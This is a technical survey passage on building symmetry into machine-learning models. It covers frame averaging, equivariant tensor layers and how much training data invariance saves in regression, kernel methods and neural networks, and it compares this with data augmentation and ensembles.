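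Some discontinuous rules for ordering points are worse than others. One rule sorts points by their first coordinate and uses later coordinates to break ties. Sverdlov and colleagues proved that the covering number for this rule grows exponentially with the number of points. Ordering points along a Hilbert curve, a path that winds through space and keeps neighbouring parts of the path close together, is also discontinuous, but its covering number grows only polynomially.

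### Averaging over a few poses

Frame averaging is a compromise between using one pose and using the whole orbit. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*. For each input $x$, a rule selects a small set of transformations $F(x)$, called a frame, and the model averages over it:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|F(x)|}\sum_{g \in F(x)} f(g^{-1}x)$$

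The rule must satisfy $F(hx) = hF(x)$, so transforming the input by $h$ also transforms its frame by $h$. Each $g$ in the old frame becomes $hg$, and since $(hg)^{-1}hx = g^{-1}x$, the network receives the same set of poses as before. The average is therefore exactly invariant, even though it covers only part of the group.

For points in space, Puny and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and so on. For example, three numbered points in the plane at (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−4, 0) have their centre at the origin and a horizontal main axis. Each axis can point either way, so the program uses both directions of each, which gives four poses. The first point lies at (2, 1), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, −1) in these poses. If we turn the points by 30 degrees, the axes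 turn with them, so the four poses stay the same.

In three dimensions there are eight poses, or four if the model should be invariant to rotations but not reflections. The axes are not uniquely defined when the points are equally spread out in two directions, as with the corners of a square. Such cases are rare, but when the points are close to one, moving them slightly can rotate the axes by a large angle.

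Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, found that using principal axes to standardise point clouds at test time reduced robustness to noise. Unstable axes are a plausible cause, but probably not the only one, because networks with equivariant layers had a similar weakness in the same benchmark.

Using more poses doesn't always remove the jumps. For reordering points in two or more dimensions, Dym and colleagues proved that the only frame that preserves continuity is the whole group. For rotations in the plane, no finite frame preserves it. They solve this by giving the poses unequal weights, which fall to zero as a pose becomes unreliable. For rotations in the plane, each point has one pose, which places that point on the positive horizontal axis. The pose gets zero weight if its point is much closer to the origin than the farthest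 point is. In the earlier example, the first point is a hundred times closer to the origin than the second, so its pose gets zero weight and the half-turn doesn't affect the prediction.

Dym and colleagues tested these methods on handwritten digits, converting each into 100 points in random order and training a small network to recognise it:

| Method | Accuracy with 1 pose at test time | Accuracy with 25 poses |
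|---|---|---|
| No invariance | 25.5% | – |
| Sampling from all orderings | 21.0% | 22.6% |
| Sorting by horizontal position | 85.6% | – |
| Better of the two weighted frames | 74.2% | 88.7% |

Sorting gave most of the improvement despite its jumps. The weighted frame added another three percentage points but needed many passes through the network. With a single pose, it did worse than sorting. Random sampling from all $100!$ orderings did not help.

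### Layers that carry vectors and tensors

For continuous rotations, a network can attach geometric quantities to each atom and combine them only through equivariant operations, which give a correspondingly rotated output when the inputs are rotated. When the molecule turns, a scalar such as a charge stays the same and a vector such as a force turns with it. Adding two vectors is equivariant, and so is multiplying a vector by a learned number or a scalar feature. Applying an ordinary nonlinearity to each coordinate of a vector is not equivariant. For example, replacing negative coordinates with zero changes (1, −1) to (1, 0). After a half-turn, the input is (−1, 1) and the result is (0, 1), but an equivariant operation would give (−1, 0).

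One simple design uses inner products to compute the weights of a sum of vectors. Villar and colleagues proved that every vector-valued function that is equivariant to rotations and reflections has the form

$$h(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} f_t\big(\text{all inner products } v_i \cdot v_j\big)\, v_t$$

The functions $f_t$ can be ordinary networks that take inner products as inputs. If the molecule rotates, the weights stay the same and the vectors rotate with it, so the output does too.

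Other networks also use higher-degree tensors, which describe features such as an axis without a preferred direction. They combine features with a tensor product, which starts by multiplying every component of one feature by every component of the other. Two vectors $u$ and $v$ in space give nine products. These combine into the inner product, which is a scalar, the cross product, which is a vector at right angles to both, and five remaining numbers, which form a tensor of degree 2. With $u = (1, 2, 0)$ and $v = (3, 0, 1)$, the inner product is 3 and the cross product is (2, −1, −6). Rotating $u$ and $v$ together leaves the inner product unchanged, rotates the cross product, and mixes the five remaining numbers only among themselves.

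In general, a feature of degree $l$ has $2l + 1$ components, so scalars have degree 0 and vectors degree 1. Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, give the usual formula for the message that an atom receives from a neighbour:

$$m^{(l_3)}_{m_3} = \sum_{m_1, m_2} C^{\,m_3 l_3}_{m_1 l_1,\, m_2 l_2}\; h^{(l_1)}_{m_1}\; R(r)\; Y^{(l_2)}_{m_2}(\hat r)$$

$h$ is the neighbour's feature, $r$ is its distance, and $\hat r$ is its direction. $R$ is a learned function of distance, and the spherical harmonics $Y$ turn the direction into a feature of degree $l_2$. The Clebsch–Gordan coefficients $C$ are fixed numbers used to sort the products into parts, like the three parts above. Training changes only how much each part contributes, so the equivariance is exact at every parameter setting, apart from rounding.

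Vectors alone can lose information. If an atom has two neighbours on opposite sides, the vectors pointing to them add up to zero, whichever way the line through them points. A degree-2 tensor retains that direction. Joshi and colleagues tested this by training one-layer networks to distinguish two orientations of each of several structures that look the same after a turn of $360/L$ degrees. For $L$ of 2, 3, 5 and 10, networks with tensors of degree $L$ or more reached 100 percent accuracy, while those with only lower-degree tensors stayed at 50 percent, no better than guessing.

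Gerhartz and colleagues replace these tensor products with local canonicalisation. Each atom has its own set of axes, which turns with the molecule, and the network expresses the atom's features in those axes. When one atom sends a vector or tensor to another, the network converts it from the sender's axes to the receiver's. The rest of the network can then use standard operations.

### Why the invariant step should come last

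A network can become invariant in its first layer, or keep equivariant features throughout and use one invariant step at the end. Cohen and Welling compared the two approaches on rotated handwritten digits, using seven-layer networks. An ordinary convolutional network had an error of 5.03 percent. Using quarter-turn convolutions and pooling over the four orientations after every layer reduced this to 3.21 percent. Keeping the orientations separate and pooling over them only after the last convolution reduced it further, to a record 2.28 percent. As in the example of the face, early pooling removes information about arrangement that later layers need.

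Joshi and colleagues proved a corresponding result for molecules and other sets of linked points. Suppose two molecules each have four atoms in a straight line, with one more atom attached at an angle at each end. In one molecule, both end atoms point up, and in the other, one points up and one points down. Each atom has the same distances and angles to its direct neighbours in both molecules, so a network whose layers pass on only invariant numbers can't distinguish them, however many layers it has. An equivariant network can pass the direction of one end along the chain and compare it with the other. In theory three layers are enough, though some networks needed more in the experiments.

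The advantage depends on which atoms exchange information. If every atom is linked to every other, Joshi and colleagues show that the two kinds of network can distinguish the same structures, provided the layers are powerful enough. Linking every pair is feasible for small molecules, but large ones usually have links only between nearby atoms. Sverdlov and Dym (2024), in *On the Expressive Power of Sparse Geometric MPNNs*, studied such sparse links for typical structures, excluding rare coincidences. Equivariant features can separate different structures whenever the links connect all the atoms, directly or through other atoms. With invariant features, this is guaranteed only if the lengths of the links determine the whole shape. The chain of six atoms doesn't meet this condition, because its ends can swing around without changing the length of any link.

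| Method | Is the invariance exact? | Groups it suits | Extra passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit averaging | Yes, over the whole group; approximate with a sample | Small finite groups | One fewer than the number of transformations |
| Weight sharing and group convolution, then pooling | Yes, apart from image edges and skipped positions | Shifts, quarter-turns, mirror images, reordering | None, but more outputs per layer |
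| Invariant inputs | Yes | Rotations, reflections and shifts of points | None |
| Canonicalisation | Yes, if the rule is consistent; predictions may jump | Any group with a usable standard pose | None, apart from finding the pose |
| Frame averaging | Yes, where the frame exists; predictions may jump without suitable weights | Rotations and reflections of points | Three in the plane and seven in space, with principal axes and reflections |
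| Equivariant vector and tensor layers, then an invariant output | Yes, apart from rounding | Continuous rotations and reflections | None, but more work per layer |

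## How much training data does a built-in invariance save?

The saving depends on the model and the task as well as on the group $G$. The usual rule of thumb is that an invariant model needs $|G|$ times fewer examples, because one example stands for a whole orbit. This would hold if an unconstrained model had to be trained on every member of an orbit, but unconstrained models also generalise from one input to similar ones. For linear regression, we can calculate the saving exactly.

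### An exact answer for linear regression

Suppose four identical sensors stand in a ring around a machine and each reports ten numbers, so every input has 40 features. The quantity to predict stays the same when the ring turns and each sensor takes its neighbour's place, so the group consists of the four cyclic shifts of the blocks of ten features. An unconstrained linear model has 40 free weights, but an invariant one has only ten because it must use the same weights for every sensor.

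Lawrence and colleagues derive the expected error of least-squares regression for both models. With $n$ examples, $d$ weights in the unconstrained model and $d_0$ free weights in the invariant one, the errors are

$$E_{\text{unconstrained}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}, \qquad E_{\text{invariant}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d_0}{n-d_0-1}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, and the error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free label of a new input. The formulas hold when the features and the noise are normally distributed and $n > d+1$.

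With a noise variance of 1 and 100 examples, the unconstrained model has an error of 40/59, or 0.68, and the invariant model has an error of 10/89, or 0.11. The unconstrained model needs 397 examples to reach 0.11, which is close to $|G| = 4$ times as many.

| Examples | Error with 40 free weights | Error with 10 free weights | Examples the 40-weight model needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 40 | 0.32 | 165 |
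| 100 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 397 |
| 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 3,997 |

Invariance cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about four in every row, but the reduction in error varies widely. With 42 examples, the unconstrained model's 40 weights can fit nearly all the noise in the labels, and its error is more than a hundred times larger than the constrained model's. With 1,000 examples, its error is about four times larger.

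The formulas contain $d_0$ but not $|G|$, so a larger group does not necessarily save more data. If the answer stays the same under any reordering of the 40 features, all the weights must be equal. Only one weight is then free, and the error with 100 examples is 1/98. The unconstrained model needs 3,961 examples to match it, about 40 times as many. This group has roughly $8 \times 10^{47}$ members, but the 40 cyclic shifts of the features would save just as much, because they also force all the weights to be equal.

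The saving can also be smaller than the size of the group. If reversing the sign of the first feature never changes the answer, the group has two members, and an invariant model must give that feature a weight of zero. The other 39 weights remain free. With 100 examples, the invariance lowers the error only from 0.68 to 0.65, which the unconstrained model can reach with 103 examples. So in linear regression, the saving is roughly $d/d_0$, the factor by which the invariance reduces the number of free weights.

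### Splitting a predictor into two parts

Much of the earlier theory compared upper bounds on the error, but a smaller upper bound for invariant models doesn't prove that their actual error is smaller. Ordinary training might find an invariant solution anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, raised this objection and proved that, for linear regression with noisy labels, the benefit of building in invariance is greater than zero.

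Their proof splits any predictor $f$ into its orbit average $\bar f$, which is invariant, and a remainder $f^\perp$, which averages to zero over every orbit:

$$f = \bar f + f^\perp$$

The four-weight image model with $a = 1$ and $b = c = d = 0$ gave outputs of 1, 0, 0 and 0 on the four copies of one image. The invariant part of these outputs is 1/4 on every copy, and the remainder is 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4.

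If the data are symmetric and the correct answer $f^*$ is invariant, the squared error splits in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^* - f)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f^* - \bar f)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f^\perp)^2\big]$$

The cross term is zero because $f^* - \bar f$ is constant on each orbit and $f^\perp$ averages to zero there. In the example, where the correct answer is 1, the error of 3/4 is the sum of 9/16 from the invariant part and 3/16 from the remainder.

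Orbit averaging removes the second term from any predictor, however it was trained. Averaging a finished model's outputs over transformed copies of a test input therefore never increases the expected squared error, provided the data are symmetric. If the data are not symmetric, the cross term may not vanish, and averaging can increase the error.

For linear regression with more than $d+1$ examples, Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the expected size of the remainder as $\sigma^2 (d - d_0)/(n-d-1)$. In the sensor example this is 30/59, or 0.51. Averaging the trained 40-weight model over the four positions of the ring therefore lowers its error from 0.68 to 0.17. The model that had only ten free weights from the start still does better, with an error of 0.11. Averaging removes the noise in the 30 unnecessary directions, but the other ten remain less accurate because the same 100 examples had to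 determine all 40 weights. The averaged model needs 130 examples to reach 0.11.

Elesedy extended the argument to kernel methods in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021). Building in the invariance improves generalisation whenever the kernel method can express at least one function that is not invariant.

### Smooth functions and finite groups

Kernel ridge regression can learn curved functions. A kernel $K(x, x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Training chooses the weights to fit the labels while penalising functions that are not smooth. With an invariant kernel, the similarity doesn't change when either input moves within its orbit, so the predictions are invariant too. One reason theorists study kernel methods is that some very wide neural networks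 behave like them.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved that the expected error with an invariant kernel is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\, \mathrm{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}$$

$M$ is the space of inputs, such as a circle or a sphere, and $M/G$ is its quotient space. Its volume, $\mathrm{vol}(M/G)$, is a length, an area or a higher-dimensional volume, depending on the dimension $d$ of $M/G$. $s$ describes how smooth the correct function is, roughly by how many derivatives it has. A larger $s$ or a smaller $d$ brings the exponent closer to 1, so the error falls faster as $n$ grows. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor for all functions of the given smoothness.

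Invariance to a finite group $G$ leaves $d$ unchanged and divides the volume by $|G|$, as long as every transformation except the identity moves some input. For example, quarter-turns reduce a circle of length $2\pi$ to a quotient space of length $\pi/2$. In the formula, dividing the volume by $|G|$ has the same effect as multiplying $n$ by $|G|$, so each example counts as $|G|$ examples. This factor is 784 for 28 by 28 pixel images that can shift in both directions and wrap around at the edges, and $10!$, or 3,628,800, for sets of ten items.

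The factor of $|G|$ comes from counting waves. Any smooth function on a circle is a sum of waves. Up to frequency 10, these are a constant plus a sine and a cosine for each frequency, 21 in total. A function that is invariant to quarter-turns contains only frequencies divisible by four, so only 5 of the 21 remain, the constant and the waves of frequency 4 and 8. Up to frequency 100, 51 of 201 remain, and the share approaches one quarter as the frequency limit rises. These counts correspond to the 10 and 40 weights in linear regression. In general, the number of invariant waves up to a high frequency is proportional to the volume of the quotient space.

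By the same count, reversing one sign saved little in the linear model because it changed only one of the 40 linear functions. On a circle, by contrast, a reflection leaves only 11 of the 21 waves up to frequency 10 unchanged, so for a method that uses many waves, building in a group of two transformations reduces the data needed by a factor of about two.

The comparison is between the best possible guarantees for invariant functions and for smooth functions in general. An ordinary method could still do better than its guarantee on some invariant functions.

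Saving data this way can also take more computation. One way to make a kernel invariant is to average it over the group, which for sets of ten items means 3,628,800 terms for every pair of inputs. According to *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025), making a function exactly symmetric by averaging can take a number of evaluations proportional to the size of the group, $|G|$, while approximate symmetry needs only a number proportional to $\log |G|$. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) avoids the average by projecting an ordinary estimate onto the invariant functions. Its algorithm's running time doesn't depend on the size of the group, and its error falls at the same rate.

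### Continuous groups lower the dimension

A continuous group can lower the dimension $d$ instead of multiplying $n$ by $|G|$, which is infinite. The surface of a sphere has two dimensions, so for a function on it with $s = 2$, the exponent is $2/(2+1)$, or 2/3. If the function is invariant to rotation about the vertical axis, each orbit is a circle of latitude, and the quotient space is a line from pole to pole. Then $d = 1$, and the exponent rises to $2/(2+0.5)$, or 0.8.

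Reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data with the lower exponent and about 18 times as much with the higher one. For a hundredfold reduction, the figures are 1,000 and 316. The proportional saving therefore grows with the accuracy required.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka calculate the dimension of the quotient space as

$$d = \dim M - \dim G + \min_{x} \dim G_x$$

where $G_x$ is the set of transformations that leave the point $x$ in place. Rotations about one axis form a one-dimensional group, and only the poles stay in place under all of them, so $d = 2 - 1 + 0 = 1$. All rotations of the sphere together form a three-dimensional group, but each point stays in place when the sphere turns about the axis through it. This gives $d = 2 - 3 + 1 = 0$. The whole sphere is one orbit, and the only invariant functions are constants.

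For a cloud of $m$ points in space, invariance to rotations and translations lowers the dimension from $3m$ to $3m - 6$. Invariance to reordering then multiplies the effective number of examples by $m!$. With ten points, the dimension falls from 30 to 24. If the correct function has only two derivatives, the exponent rises from 2/17 to 2/14, and halving the error takes 128 times as much data instead of 362 times. Even with this large improvement, learning a rough function of many variables still takes a great deal of data.

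### How soon the full saving arrives

The share of invariant waves approaches $1/|G|$ only at high frequencies, which a learner with few examples can't fit. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) analyses this effect in kernel regression, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and groups that reorder the coordinates. In its bound, building in the invariance has the same effect as increasing the number of examples from $n$ to $n/\nu$, where $\nu$ is close to the largest share of invariant functions among those too complex to fit easily with $n$ examples. As $n$ grows, $\nu$ falls to $1/|G|$.

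When an input has three numbers and the first two can swap places, 2 of the 3 independent linear functions are invariant. So are 3 of the 5 new patterns that appear at degree 2, and 11 of the 21 that appear at degree 10. The invariant share approaches one half slowly because a swap leaves much of the input in place. Shifting all the coordinates at once changes more of the input, so the share falls faster when there are many coordinates.

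Bietti and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 12 coordinates. One group could swap the members of each of six pairs independently, which gives $2^6 = 64$ transformations. Another could shift the coordinates cyclically within each of two blocks of six, which gives $6^2 = 36$. The improvement took more training data to appear for the group of 64, even though that group should eventually save more data.

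Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, considered a different limit, in which the number of input coordinates $d$ grows with the number of examples. An ordinary kernel method then needs somewhat more than $d^\ell$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $\ell$, and an invariant one needs somewhat more than $d^{\ell-\alpha}$. Invariance therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about $d^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ depends on the group. For cyclic shifts of a one-dimensional signal, $\alpha = 1$, so the factor is $d$, the group size. For a square image that can shift only horizontally, $\alpha = 1/2$, so the factor is $\sqrt{d}$, which is again the number of shifts.

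The saving does not match the group size for a smooth signal that is described by $d$ wave coefficients and can shift by any distance. The group of shifts is infinite, but the saving is still only about $d$. Mei and colleagues use this example to warn against estimating the saving from the number of augmented copies one could make. As in linear regression, the saving depends on how many functions the invariance rules out.

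Experiments tested the predictions on signals with $d = 30$ coordinates. For cyclic polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3, the ordinary kernel's error dropped when the number of examples reached the order of $d$, $d^2$ and $d^3$ respectively. The invariant kernel needed only a constant number, order $d$ and order $d^2$. On randomly shifted handwritten digits, the invariant kernel also needed far fewer examples. The estimated saving grew with the number of image frequencies kept and then levelled off, probably because the highest frequencies vary little in real images.

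Averaging the ordinary method's outputs after training removed three quarters of the error in the sensor example but gave almost no improvement in the analysis by Mei and colleagues, because the errors have different causes. In the sensor example, the error comes from noise in the weights, much of which cancels in the average. In the setting of Mei and colleagues, the ordinary method learns the low-degree part of the function almost perfectly but none of the rest, and averaging can't supply what it hasn't learned.

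### Counting orbits in the training set

These results assume a mathematically convenient distribution of inputs. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, Zhu, An and Huang (2021) start from the actual training set instead. They define its sample covering number $N$ as the size of the smallest subset from which the transformations can produce all the other examples. The transformations need not form a group, so cropping is allowed.

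If a model's outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, Zhu and colleagues bound its Rademacher complexity by

$$24B\sqrt{N/n}$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random plus-or-minus labels on the training inputs. A low value limits the gap between training error and error on new data. If the training set contains all 16 four-bit strings, each many times, invariance to cyclic shifts reduces $N$ from 16 to 6, the number of orbits (groups of strings that are shifts of one another). The invariant model therefore needs about 2.7 times fewer examples for the same guarantee. The guarantee is weak, though. The complexity can never exceed $B$, so the bound is informative only if the number of training examples, $n$, is more than 576 times $N$.

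A more basic problem with the bound is that no two images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are rotated versions of each other. The smallest subset whose rotations cover the training set is therefore the whole set, and the bound stays at $24B$ however many images there are. Zhu and colleagues address this by assuming that a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. An image then counts as covered if a transformed version of another image is close to it.

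They estimated these approximate covering numbers for several transformations, then trained a standard image network on data augmented with each one, so their results concern learned rather than built-in invariance. On CIFAR-10, cropping had the smallest covering number and improved accuracy most. With 100 training images per class, it raised accuracy from 41.1 to 50.5 percent, while rotation raised it to 47.0 and flipping to 44.2. With the full training set, cropping raised accuracy from 85.4 to 92.5 percent. On images of three-dimensional objects, changes of viewpoint had the smallest covering number and improved accuracy most.

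A smaller gap between training and test accuracy does not always mean higher test accuracy. Zhu and colleagues penalised the network for changing its output with the viewpoint. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap shrank from 8.2 to 1.0 percentage points. Test accuracy rose from 91.8 to 94.7 percent, then fell to 91.9 because the network could no longer fit its training data as well.

### Measuring the saving in neural networks

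None of these theorems covers an ordinary neural network of limited size trained in the usual way. Adly therefore measured how the saving changes with the size of the group, using an artificial task with a known symmetry. The inputs are points in the plane at random angles $\theta$ around the origin. The correct label is "yes" where $\cos(n\theta)$ is positive, which forms a pattern of $n$ petals. Rotating a point by $360/n$ degrees never changes its correct label, so the group has $n$ members. Adly used 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 petals and gave 5 percent of the examples the wrong label.

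All five models use the same small network with 1,185 parameters:

- The invariant model averages the network's outputs over the $n$ rotated copies of each input.
- The unconstrained model processes only the original input.
- The regularised model is the unconstrained one with a penalty on large weights, to check whether any restriction of similar strength would help.
- The wrong-group model averages over $n$ rotated copies too, but with only 0.7 times the correct angle between them.
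- The augmented model uses the correct rotated copies in training but processes a single input when tested.

For each model, Adly recorded the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80 percent accuracy. Adly tested sizes from 50 to 6,400, doubling each time. The last column of the table comes from a second, smaller experiment with new random seeds and a faster training procedure.

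| Petals, or group size | Invariant | Unconstrained | Wrong group | Saving | Saving in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | Not reached | 16 | 2 |

The task gets harder with more petals, so even the invariant model tends to need more data. Adly therefore compared how much data the two models needed. If the saving equals $|G|$, doubling the group doubles the saving, and a log-log plot of the saving against group size has a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.28, so doubling the group multiplied the saving by about 2.4. The regularised model had a slope of −0.04, so a general penalty on the weights doesn't explain the result. The invariant model's slope stayed between 1.12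 and 1.28 when Adly replaced up to 30 percent of the training labels with ones that break the symmetry.

The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 0.92 to 2.05 if we treat every entry in the table as exact. If we also allow for random variation between training runs, the interval is −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. Adly calculated this wider interval from the second experiment, where the average slope was only 0.54 and the saving at 12 petals was 2, down from 16.

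Another limitation is that the training-set sizes doubled at each step, so every measured saving has to be a power of two. Adly repeated the comparison with more closely spaced sizes, but the result was inconclusive, with a slope of −0.82 and an interval from −4.82 to 1.71. That run covered only 4, 6 and 8 petals, and with 8 petals the unconstrained model never reached the target within the limit of 1,600 examples. The slope also depends on the accuracy target. In the second experiment, it fell from 0.96 for a target of 70 percent to 0.14 for 85 percent.

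Adly also decided to compare slopes only after seeing the first results, and describes the study as exploratory. The measurements are consistent with a saving that grows with the size of the group, but they are too imprecise to show whether it grows in proportion to $|G|$.

### What happens with the wrong symmetry

The evidence on the wrong-group model is clearer. With three or more petals, it needed at least four times as many examples as the unconstrained model, and with 12 petals it never reached the target. The invariant model's slope was 1.97 higher than the wrong-group model's, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26. The wrong-group model's slope relative to the unconstrained model was −0.77, but the interval, from −1.93 to 1.48, includes zero. The evidence that it does worse than the unconstrained model therefore comes mainly from the individual entries in the table.

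With four petals, the correct rotations are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but the wrong-group model uses 0, 63, 126 and 189. A point inside a petal and its rotated copies can then have different labels, and averaging mixes them. If the network has learned the wave $\cos 4\theta$, which matches the petals exactly, averaging shrinks it to about 18 percent of its strength and shifts it slightly. The four wrong angles don't form a group, so the averaged model isn't exactly invariant to any nontrivial rotation. The control shows that averaging over the wrong copies does harm, but it doesn't test a model that is exactly invariant to the wrong group of rotations.

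### Why the augmented model failed and then matched

In the main experiment, the augmented model never reached 80 percent accuracy with three or more petals, even with 6,400 examples. This is weaker evidence against augmentation than it seems, because Adly's augmented model averages the network's *outputs* over the copies during training, whereas ordinary augmentation averages the losses.

This kind of training only requires the average output to be right. In the four-weight image model, weights of $a = 4$ and $b = c = d = 0$ give outputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 on the four copies of the image with one black pixel. Their average is 1, the correct answer, so the loss is zero and training stops. But if we then test the model on single images, as Adly did, every answer is wrong.

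In the second experiment, Adly also averaged the augmented model's outputs over the orbit at test time. The augmented and invariant models then needed the same number of examples for every number of petals, and their validation accuracies were identical after every pass through the data in all 245 pairs of runs. They matched because a network that averages its outputs over the orbit in both training and testing is the invariant model. Ordinary augmentation would not in general produce the same training run.

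## Can training on augmented data produce the same model?

For some models, training on augmented data gives exactly the same result as building in the invariance. Linear regression with a penalty on large weights has the same solution whether we train on every transformed copy of the data or allow only invariant weights. The average of many neural networks can also become exactly invariant through augmentation. A single network usually becomes only approximately invariant, and mainly on inputs that resemble its training data.

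### Ridge regression gives an exact match

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, which is a positive number $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, $\|w\|^2$. Suppose that every transformation reorders or rotates the input features, so that it changes no lengths. With all the copies in the training set, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\big(w\cdot gx_i-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

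If we use infinitely many random copies, or if the group is continuous, the inner sum becomes an average over the whole group, and the argument below is the same.

We can split the weights, like the predictor in Elesedy and Zaidi's proof, into an invariant part $\bar w$, which is the average of $w$ over its own orbit, and a remainder $w^\perp$. In the four-pixel image model, for example, the weights (4, 0, 0, 0) split into (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, −1, −1, −1). When we expand the square, the cross term vanishes as it did there, because the sum includes every copy. The two parts are also at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to $\|w\|^2$. This leaves

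$$\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\bar w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2+\lambda\|\bar w\|^2\Big]+\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}(w^\perp\cdot gx_i)^2+\lambda\|w^\perp\|^2\Big]$$

The first bracket is ridge regression on the original examples, restricted to invariant weights. The second bracket is never negative, and it is zero only when $w^\perp=0$. Both methods therefore have the same solution for the same $\lambda$, regardless of the number of examples or their orientations.

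For the image with one black pixel and the label 1, both methods set all four weights to $1/(1+4\lambda)$. The weights match only if both methods use the same penalty, so a program that stores the invariant model as a single shared weight must count that weight four times in the penalty.

The penalty matters when the training inputs don't cover every direction. Suppose the only training image has two black pixels on a diagonal, with the label 2. Turning it produces only the two diagonals, so any weights with $a+c=2$ and $b+d=2$ fit both perfectly. The weights (2, 2, 0, 0) fit, but they give 2 for a single black pixel at the top left and 0 for one at the bottom right. Their sum of squares is 8, compared with 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1), so even a tiny penalty selects equal weights.

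*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) gives a related result for linear models with other convex losses, provided the inputs span all directions. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the separate losses. With such a loss, replacing $w$ by its orbit average can't increase the augmented loss. This argument fails for most neural networks, because averaging the parameters of several good networks can produce a bad one.

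### Augmentation makes the training loss less noisy

Augmentation can help even when it doesn't make the model invariant. The ordinary training loss depends partly on which members of each orbit happen to be in the data set, and averaging the loss over each orbit removes this randomness.

The four images with one black pixel all have the label 1. The image model with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) gets one of them right, with a loss of 0, and the other three wrong, with a loss of 1. If the data set contains one of the four at random, the measured loss is 0 or 1, with a variance of 3/16. The augmented loss is 3/4 whichever image we draw, so its variance is zero. Augmentation doesn't remove the variance that comes from differences between orbits, because it doesn't add any new orbits.

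Chen and colleagues prove that if the data are symmetric, averaging over orbits never increases the variance of any function of the data, including the gradients used in training. They also calculate how much this improves the trained parameters when there are many examples. For maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, augmentation can beat ordinary training. But it can't always match a method that searches only among the invariant parameters, even with unlimited data and every copy in the training set. So the exact match in ridge regression doesn't extend to all statistical models.

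In practice, training draws transformations at random, which adds some noise back. Lyle and colleagues point out that this can offset part of the reduction in variance. They also note that some gradient noise may help a network generalise, so less variance is not always better.

### The average of many networks can be exactly invariant

An ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random parameters, train separately, and average their outputs. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant, even though its individual networks are not, if the training data includes every transformed copy of each example under a finite group.

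Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that describes how very wide networks learn. With a squared loss, the average prediction after training for a time $t$ is

$$\mu_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)\,Y$$

Here $X$ is the list of augmented training inputs, $Y$ contains their labels, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\Theta(x,X)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs, $\Theta$ alone is the table of similarities among the training inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

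For a fully connected network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the similarity of two inputs doesn't change if we transform both. Comparing $gx$ with the training inputs is therefore the same as comparing $x$ with those inputs after the reverse transformation. Since the augmented set contains every copy, the reverse transformation only reorders the set. In an invariant task, all copies of an example have the same label, so the new order doesn't affect the prediction, and $\mu_t(gx)=\mu_t(x)$. This is true even if $x$ doesn't resemble the training data or training isn't complete.

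Real ensembles have a finite number of networks of finite width, and augmentation with a continuous group can't include every transformed copy. Gerken and Kessel derived bounds on the resulting errors and tested ensembles on the energies of a grid of small magnets, pictures of clothing and microscope images of tissue. Even small ensembles were close to equivariant.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the requirement of infinite width. Its theorem covers any compact group, and training can use random transformations in small batches. The image model with two black pixels on a diagonal shows why it works. Suppose we train without a penalty, by small gradient steps on all the turned copies. The steps change $a$ and $c$ by equal amounts, and $b$ and $d$ too, so any initial difference within each pair remains:

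| Starting weights | Weights after training | Output for one black pixel at the top left |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 |
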